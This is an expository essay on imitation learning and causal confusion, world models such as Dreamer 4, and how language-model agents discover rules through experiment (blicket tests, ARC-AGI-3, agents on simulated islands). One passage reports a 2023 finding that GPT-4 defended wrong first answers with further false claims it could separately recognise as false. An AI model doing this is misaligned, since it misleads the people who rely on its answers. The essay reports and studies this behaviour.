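Imitators can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from videos taken inside a car. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on instead of when someone steps into the road.

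A simple calculation shows why ordinary training can favour this mistake. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The light comes on one frame after she starts braking and goes off one frame after she stops. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then right in 598 of the 600 frames, or 99.7% of the time. A rule that depends on spotting pedestrians will probably make more mistakes. But when the network drives by the light rule, the light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, and the light never comes on.

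Giving an imitator more information can therefore make it perform worse. In several simple games and control tasks, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input. The imitator predicted the expert's actions well, but it either needed many more recordings to perform as well as it had without this information or failed completely. They also cite a study of driving in a video game in which networks given the car's past positions predicted people's driving better than networks without them, but had about twice as many collisions.

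Their remedy relies on intervention. They train one network that can work with any combination of its inputs, test different combinations by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do, and keep the one that works best. In the driving example, a short test drive would show that the dashboard light is a poor guide.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of the problem, in which an imitator that can see the recent past learns to repeat its last action. Researchers disagree about why such failures happen. Some blame the imitator's small errors, which lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes further errors.

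Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this problem a persistent hazard of imitation learning. They describe current robot models that associate actions with a particular camera angle and make little use of their instructions. They also found a new version of the problem when training a small network to correct a large robot model. Suppose the large model proposes moving 5 millimetres to the right and a human operator moves 2 millimetres instead. The small network should learn a correction of −3. But if it receives the proposal as an input, it can learn to cancel the 5 and predict the operator's whole movement from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that training can't distinguish this from learning a correction, so they leave the proposal out of the input.

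Dreamer 4 includes similar precautions. Its network receives the current task, such as finding a diamond, so that the agent can choose suitable actions. In the recordings, players who are looking for diamonds are more likely to find them, so a world model that received the task might predict a diamond just because the task was to find one. Hafner and colleagues therefore withhold the task from the part of the network that predicts what will happen. They also train that part on ordinary stretches of play, without adding extra successes, which could make its predictions too optimistic.

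### When an imitator believes its own guesses

A different error arises when the expert in the recordings knew something that the imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and that it contained the prize, but not how the expert knew.

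For someone watching the expert, it is reasonable to conclude that whichever box the expert picks contains the prize. An imitator that doesn't know where the prize is will pick at random, since the expert picked each box half the time. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will be certain that it has found the prize:

P(prize | box 1 chosen) = 1.

Its choice was an intervention, however, and says nothing about where the prize is. The correct prediction is

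P(prize | do(choose box 1)) = ½.

The error can grow when the imitator repeats a choice. Suppose the expert is right only 90% of the time. An imitator that picks box 1 will then assign a 90% chance to the prize being there, and almost 99% if it picks box 1 again before looking inside. Ortega and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could make a similar mistake. Once it has said by chance that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may treat its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

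The solution is to learn from the results of one's actions without treating the actions themselves as evidence. This requires information about which actions are the system's own and what might have influenced the expert. The problem disappears if the imitator can see everything relevant that the expert saw. Lampinen's network could succeed partly because its expert started with no information about the causal graph and gained it only from experiments that also appeared in the recordings.

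*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) shows that this problem and the brake-light problem can both be treated as hidden confounding. It is harder to tell how much the problem with self-generated actions affects today's chatbots. In 2023 Muru Zhang and his colleagues found that GPT-4 often defended a wrong first answer with further false claims, 87% of which it could identify as false when asked separately. This fits Ortega's account, although a model might also defend its answer because people in its training text tend to defend theirs. Most current models have since had more reinforcement learning, which scores them on the results of their own actions. This should make the problem less serious, though it may persist in situations unlike those in training.

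### Videos that look right

A system can also produce convincing videos without learning the rules behind them. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and his colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that followed simple laws of motion. The generators did very well with speeds like those in training. But when training had covered only slow and fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed often slowed down or sped up to match the slow or fast ones. If all the blue objects in training had been balls, a blue square could turn into a ball. The generators seem to have copied the most similar examples instead of learning a law that applied to all of them.

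Minecraft models have shown a similar weakness. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several world models. In one older model, when the player placed a few blocks, the model added a large structure that the player had not built. People who place a few blocks in the recordings usually go on to build something, so the prediction fit how players behave, even though Minecraft itself would not have added the structure. The player completed five tasks in that model, none in another, and 14 in Dreamer 4.

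Larger and better-designed models have therefore corrected some of these errors, but only in situations that their training covers. Ghosh and colleagues warn that video models still produce physically impossible results when the agents in a scene start to behave differently. More realistic pictures would not fix this. Some models in the PlayWorld study wrongly predicted that grasps would succeed, and those predictions could look perfectly realistic.

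### Watch first, or learn from experience?

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop V-JEPA, has long argued that machines should learn mostly by observation and then use a small amount of interaction to learn what their actions do. Assran, LeCun and colleagues present V-JEPA 2 as a step towards this. LeCun still treats action as essential, because by his definition a world model has to predict the results of an agent's own actions.

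In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that future agents will learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They want rewards to come more from measurable results, such as exam scores or carbon dioxide levels, than from people's opinions of an answer. They also say that an agent that only imitates human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. For example, an agent trained to reason like people of three centuries ago might explain everything with Newtonian mechanics, and it would have to make predictions and test them to discover anything better.

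LeCun's position is well supported when many recordings exist and the machine needs to learn how familiar things behave. The Minecraft and robot arm results show that the machine can then learn a lot from a little action data. Silver and Sutton have the stronger case when the important events are missing from the recordings, as missed grasps often are, or when nobody has yet found the answer. Zhu treats the two kinds of data as complementary. He also points out that text often describes what people did and what happened next, so even a language model's passive training includes reports of interventions.

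A machine can get far in mathematics without any experience of handling objects. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). The same month, five outside experts accepted another of its AI proofs, which established that a basic quantum theory of forces is mathematically well defined (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

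But a system can learn mathematics by interaction too. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Each attempt was an action, and the checker's output was its result. That output depends only on the proof, so it avoids the confounding that makes physical experiments difficult. Success in mathematics is therefore evidence that a machine can learn to reason without physical contact, but not that it can do so from recordings alone.

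Robots still have more trouble with the physical world. In June 2026, ABC News quoted Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug, and that the geometry and contact involved are much more complex than predicting the next word. Five months later, Guo and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had completed 99.6% of a selection of simulated robot tasks with careful prompting and no extra training. They tested a different model on a real robot, where it had to plug a connector into a socket. It succeeded in 10% of trials at first, and in 53% after they added two hours of data from a person who took over when it went wrong.

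## How well do language-model agents work out rules by experiment?

A language model learns most of what it knows about the physical world from text, which includes many descriptions of what happens when people flip switches or drop glasses. It can therefore answer many causal questions from memory. To test whether it can also discover causes that nobody has written about, researchers make it an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out the actions it picks and reports the results. They then give it a device or a game with unknown rules.

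### Any one, or both together

The simplest such device is the blicket detector, a machine that turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. In these experiments, it follows one of two rules. Under the "any" (disjunctive) rule, a single blicket is enough. Under the "both" (conjunctive) rule, the machine turns on only when both blickets are on it.

Suppose A and B are blickets and C and D are not. Under the "any" rule, a player can find the blickets by putting each object on the machine by itself. Under the "both" rule, all four tests leave the machine off, so the player learns that the "any" rule is wrong but not which objects are blickets. A better method is to put all four objects on and take each one off in turn, replacing it before removing the next. The machine turns off only when A or B is removed. The two searches take about the same number of tests, so neither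 rule should be much harder for a player who considers both from the start.

Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, let 85 children aged four and five experiment with three objects on a virtual machine. Some had first seen the two rules demonstrated on two other machines, while others had seen demonstrations that left the rules unclear. On average, the children turned on the new machine within 25 seconds but went on playing for about three minutes. Those who had seen both rules tried an average of 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, and the others tried 3.8. Afterwards, they were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, though they made mistakes.

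In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave a simplified version of the task to learning algorithms. After up to three million training steps, reinforcement learning algorithms mastered the cases they had trained on but did badly on cases the researchers had held back for testing. They could quickly tell which rule a new machine followed, but not which objects were blickets. The researchers caution that there were only a few possible cases to learn from. The children also had four years of experience with other objects, while the algorithms started with none.

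A network that learned from recordings did much better when the recordings contained more exploration. After training on random play, it scored an average of 0.16 out of 3. The random players often ended their exploration almost at once. When they had to explore for at least 15 steps, a network trained on the new recordings scored 2.37. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the early language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the causal structure from observations alone.

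### Language models that reason like adults

Adults tend to assume the "any" rule even when the evidence favours the other rule, while four-year-olds follow the evidence. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that most language models share the adults' bias.

The researchers turned the blicket test into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step, an agent could put one object on the machine or take one off. After up to 32 steps, it had to say whether each object was a blicket. If any set of objects might be the blickets and either rule might apply, N objects allow 2ᴺ⁺¹ hypotheses, which is 32 for four objects and 512 for eight. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that always took the step with the highest expected information gain. It found the answer every time under both rules and took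 a similar number of steps for each.

The language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "both" rule than under the "any" rule. Some eliminated hypotheses more slowly than a player who moved objects at random. To separate poor experiments from poor reasoning, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models records of the program's perfect experiments. All of the models improved under the "both" rule, so their own experiments had been part of the problem. But only one, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, came close to a perfect score. The others still drew wrong conclusions from data that allowed only one answer.

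The researchers suspect that the models learned this bias from text written by adults, but they did not test this explanation. The bias might also be a reasonable starting assumption, since most lamps need only one switch, but it is a mistake to keep it after the evidence has ruled it out.

Their remedy has the model generate more hypotheses before it acts. The model writes each one as a short program, such as "the light is on if object 0 and object 7 are both on the machine", and the system discards duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then looks for a step that will eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and the system deletes every program the result contradicts. When the models started with enough different hypotheses, they did equally well under both rules. The method works because any hypothesis about the machine fits in a line of code that a computer can check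 at once, which is not true of most scientific hypotheses.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to look for counterexamples. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failing to Falsify* with the psychologist Peter Wason's number puzzle. The player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and proposes other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects that each number must be two more than the last may try 8, 10, 12, which fits. But that triple would also fit if the numbers only had to rise, whereas 1, 2, 5 would fit only this second rule and so distinguish the two. Eleven language models often proposed triples that fit their own hypotheses. Prompting them to consider counterexamples raised the average share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. The researchers then trained models to consider counterexamples without the prompt, and the training also showed promise on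 the blicket test.

### Newer models and active adults

Most earlier experiments with adults let them only watch, which may have made them look worse at working out rules than they are. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults choose their own tests on a machine with four objects, two of which made it work. They gave six language models the same task. The table shows how often the adults and each model identified both the rule and the exact set of objects that made the machine work.

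| Who chose the tests | "Both" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

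Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers under the "both" rule, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded, it had used about as many tests as successful adults (10.4 compared with 11.2). The "both" rule was still much harder for the other models, so at least some models still had the bias that GX-Chen and colleagues described.

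The adults did better when they chose their own tests. Under the "both" rule, 69% of those who chose identified the right objects, compared with 45% of yoked partners who watched the same tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. Only 12% of them succeeded, so planning one test and seeing the results of another seems to be worse than just watching.

The blicket machine is also an unusually clean experiment, because only the objects placed on it can turn it on, and the same objects always give the same result. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, point out that real scientific discovery involves hidden confounders, biased samples and measurement errors, which earlier benchmarks for AI scientists had not explicitly included.

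### Games without instructions

An agent in a blicket test knows that it has to find the blickets, but in the games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) it receives no instructions and has to work out even what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released it in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has several levels, which combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels in total. The foundation keeps another 110 games private for its own evaluations and a competition, so that nobody can practise on them.

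Suppose an agent is given a grid containing a blue square, some grey walls, a yellow tile and a red box. It presses "up" and the blue square moves, so the agent knows what it controls. It moves the square into the red box, and nothing happens. It moves the square over the yellow tile, and the square turns red. When the agent moves the square back to the box, the level ends. The square may have to match the colour of the box, or touching the tile may unlock the box regardless of colour. The agent has passed the level without learning which is true, and a second level with tiles of several colours could expose a wrong guess.

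Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing for the first time. If people needed 20 actions for a level and the agent takes 40, it receives (20/40)² = 25% of the credit. *VISTA* (2026) explains that an agent earns up to 115% for a level if it uses fewer actions than people, and nothing if it doesn't finish the level. Later levels count more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

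People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. Models' results depend heavily on the harness, the program that controls what a model sees and remembers between actions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the low score of its model GPT-5.6 tripled when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these changes, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

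In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a harness that also preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had not published these games, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with the second kind of harness. In the competition, where systems must run offline on limited hardware, the winner scored 72.56%.

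ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra turned the games into short logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a similar procedure into a smaller system. Its agents test a hypothesis with a short series of actions, then record in a file which rules they have confirmed and which they have rejected. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without being trained on the test games or taught a strategy for exploring.

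An agent can score high without experimenting well, because the scoring rewards guessing the right rule at once and penalizes extra actions spent checking it. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of 100 plays by a smaller model, describes the model as stating rules without testing them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) notes that the games also rely on familiar ideas about objects and space. Good guesses may be harder where those ideas don't apply.

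Low scores can be misleading too. When *DiG-bench* (2026) expressed the logic of five games in short strings of text, people lost their advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the number of steps needed. Part of that advantage may have come from seeing the grid better, though the text games were not exact copies of the grid games.

AutumnBench, which Archana Warrier and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests more directly what an agent has learned. The agent first explores a small grid world with no goal or score. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a sequence of events, plan how to reach a given state, or notice when the rules have changed. An agent that knew one way to win but not how the world worked would have trouble with these tasks. In tests on 43 worlds, 517 people did better than three leading models of the time. These models were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so their scores are a poor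 guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Writing a world as a set of laws

An agent that writes down the rules of a game has a world model that people can read and check. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built OneLife, a system that writes such a model after a single run through a dangerous game. The game was a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and fights zombies. They gave the system no goals or rewards specific to the game.

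After the run, the system proposes many small laws, each of which is a short program with a precondition and an effect. For example, if a zombie is near the player, the law might say that the zombie will probably move closer. Many of the proposed laws are wrong, so each gets a weight, θ, which the system adjusts to fit what happened in the run. The model combines all the laws that apply:

P(outcome) ∝ φ₁(outcome)^θ₁ × φ₂(outcome)^θ₂ × …,

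where φ is the probability that a law gives to the outcome. Suppose the player is to the left of a zombie that can move left or right. One law says that zombies chase the player and gives 80% to "left", while another says that they flee and gives 20% to "left". If both have a weight of 1, both products are 0.16 and the model predicts each direction with equal probability. If zombies nearly always chased the player during the run, the weight of the second law should fall towards zero. Any number to the power of zero is 1, so that law then has no effect, and the model predicts "left" with a probability of 80%.

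The researchers tested whether the model could distinguish the game's true next state from false ones. In 16 of 23 scenarios, it did better than an earlier system that also wrote programs. They could also simulate different strategies inside the model and identify the better ones. Unlike the robot video models, this kind of model contains a list of its variables and of what each law depends on, so a person can change one law and work out what follows.

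However, OneLife receives a complete description of the game at every step, so it doesn't have to find the variables in an image or infer unseen causes. It also proposes its laws after exploration ends and can't go back to test a doubtful one. Crafter was public long before the experiment, so the language model that proposed the laws may have learned something about the game in training.

### Thirty hours on an island

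Agents in these tests usually have a goal, even if it is only to find the rules. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left agents alone with no task. They put 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour for 30 hours, each island reset and its agent lost all memory of the session except what it had written in its files.

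The agents climbed hills, built towers and drew pictures with the cubes. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and later bowled the rock at ten cubes. Another made itself hop around a circle of cubes without touching the ground. The agents also ran experiments. One noticed that a cube thrown during a jump went unusually far, predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, and confirmed it.

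To test whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 identical agents that had no experience of the island.

- When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the 13 newcomers. There were only enough cubes for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough created more.
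- When asked to put objects on the island's highest point, experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and newcomers 3.5.
- When asked to throw a cube up there without climbing, three experienced agents failed, compared with more than half of the newcomers.
- When asked to build the tallest tower they could, the two groups did about equally well.

The underlying model had not changed, so anything the agents had learned must have been in their files. The researchers confirmed this by erasing particular notes. When they removed everything one agent had written about making cubes with the rock, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores stayed the same. Another agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a cube onto the highest point after losing its notes on throwing in mid-jump. Six agents had discovered that technique, which the island's designers had not known was possible.

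Some of the agents' notes were wrong. One agent wrote that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and throwing them was better. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Another concluded that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no air resistance. The throws it compared also differed in other ways.

These results show that agents can gain useful knowledge without an assigned task. The players were compared with newcomers that had no experience, so the results don't show that play is a better way to learn than practice. A fairer test would compare the players with agents that had spent 30 hours on set tasks or moving at random. The useful discoveries seem to have come mainly from exploring and testing. For example, an agent that drew a new picture in each of 25 sessions never found out how to get onto a raised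 platform.

It is also unclear how much of this was the agents' own idea. The researchers told them in a file that they were curious, got bored easily and loved to explore, and separately instructed them to record what they learned. Five more agents ran without the file, but all 13 agents whose learning was tested had it. The model's training data presumably included many descriptions of bowling and basketball too, so the games may be imitations of human play. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying memorized examples, since they learned facts about a new world and later used them. That is convincing evidence that the agents learned, but it doesn't settle whether they bowled because of their instructions, in imitation of people, or for some other reason.

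### Do large models only pass on what people know?

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued in 2023 that large models are very good at imitation but poor at discovery. In their view, a language model resembles writing, the printing press or a library, because it helps people pass on what others have learned. Children, they argued, also try to find out what is true and revise their beliefs when an experiment contradicts them. In 2025, Gopnik worked with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans to develop the argument that large models are tools for passing on culture.

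The evidence for the 2023 argument included the blicket tests and a study of tools. In the tool study, people and models had to choose an object for a job when the usual tool was missing. For example, someone without a compass can draw a circle by tracing the bottom of a teapot, but a ruler doesn't help, even though rulers and compasses usually go together. The models were good at identifying which objects usually go together, but generally worse than children and adults at finding a new use for an object.

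All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and a strong version of the argument no longer fits the evidence. GPT-5 solved the "both" version of the blicket test more often than adults did, in a study Gopnik co-authored. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unpublished games in fewer actions than most people, and the agents on the island found a technique that the island's designers didn't know about. Recent AI proofs in mathematics were also new, but they concern logical consequences rather than causes.

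A weaker version of the claim is still well supported. In each of these causal tests, the agent made its discovery by acting and seeing the result rather than by recalling text. Its training may have taught it how to experiment, since records of other people's experiments can teach that, but it still needed new data from its own interventions. Many of today's models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so they no longer learn from text alone.

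The games and machines in these tests are small, respond immediately and have rules that people designed to be found, so good results on them don't settle Gopnik's doubts about discovery. In a harder test, a model would have to find something that nobody had arranged for it to find, such as a better method for training AI systems. Many researchers fail at this too, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same problem and the same budget.
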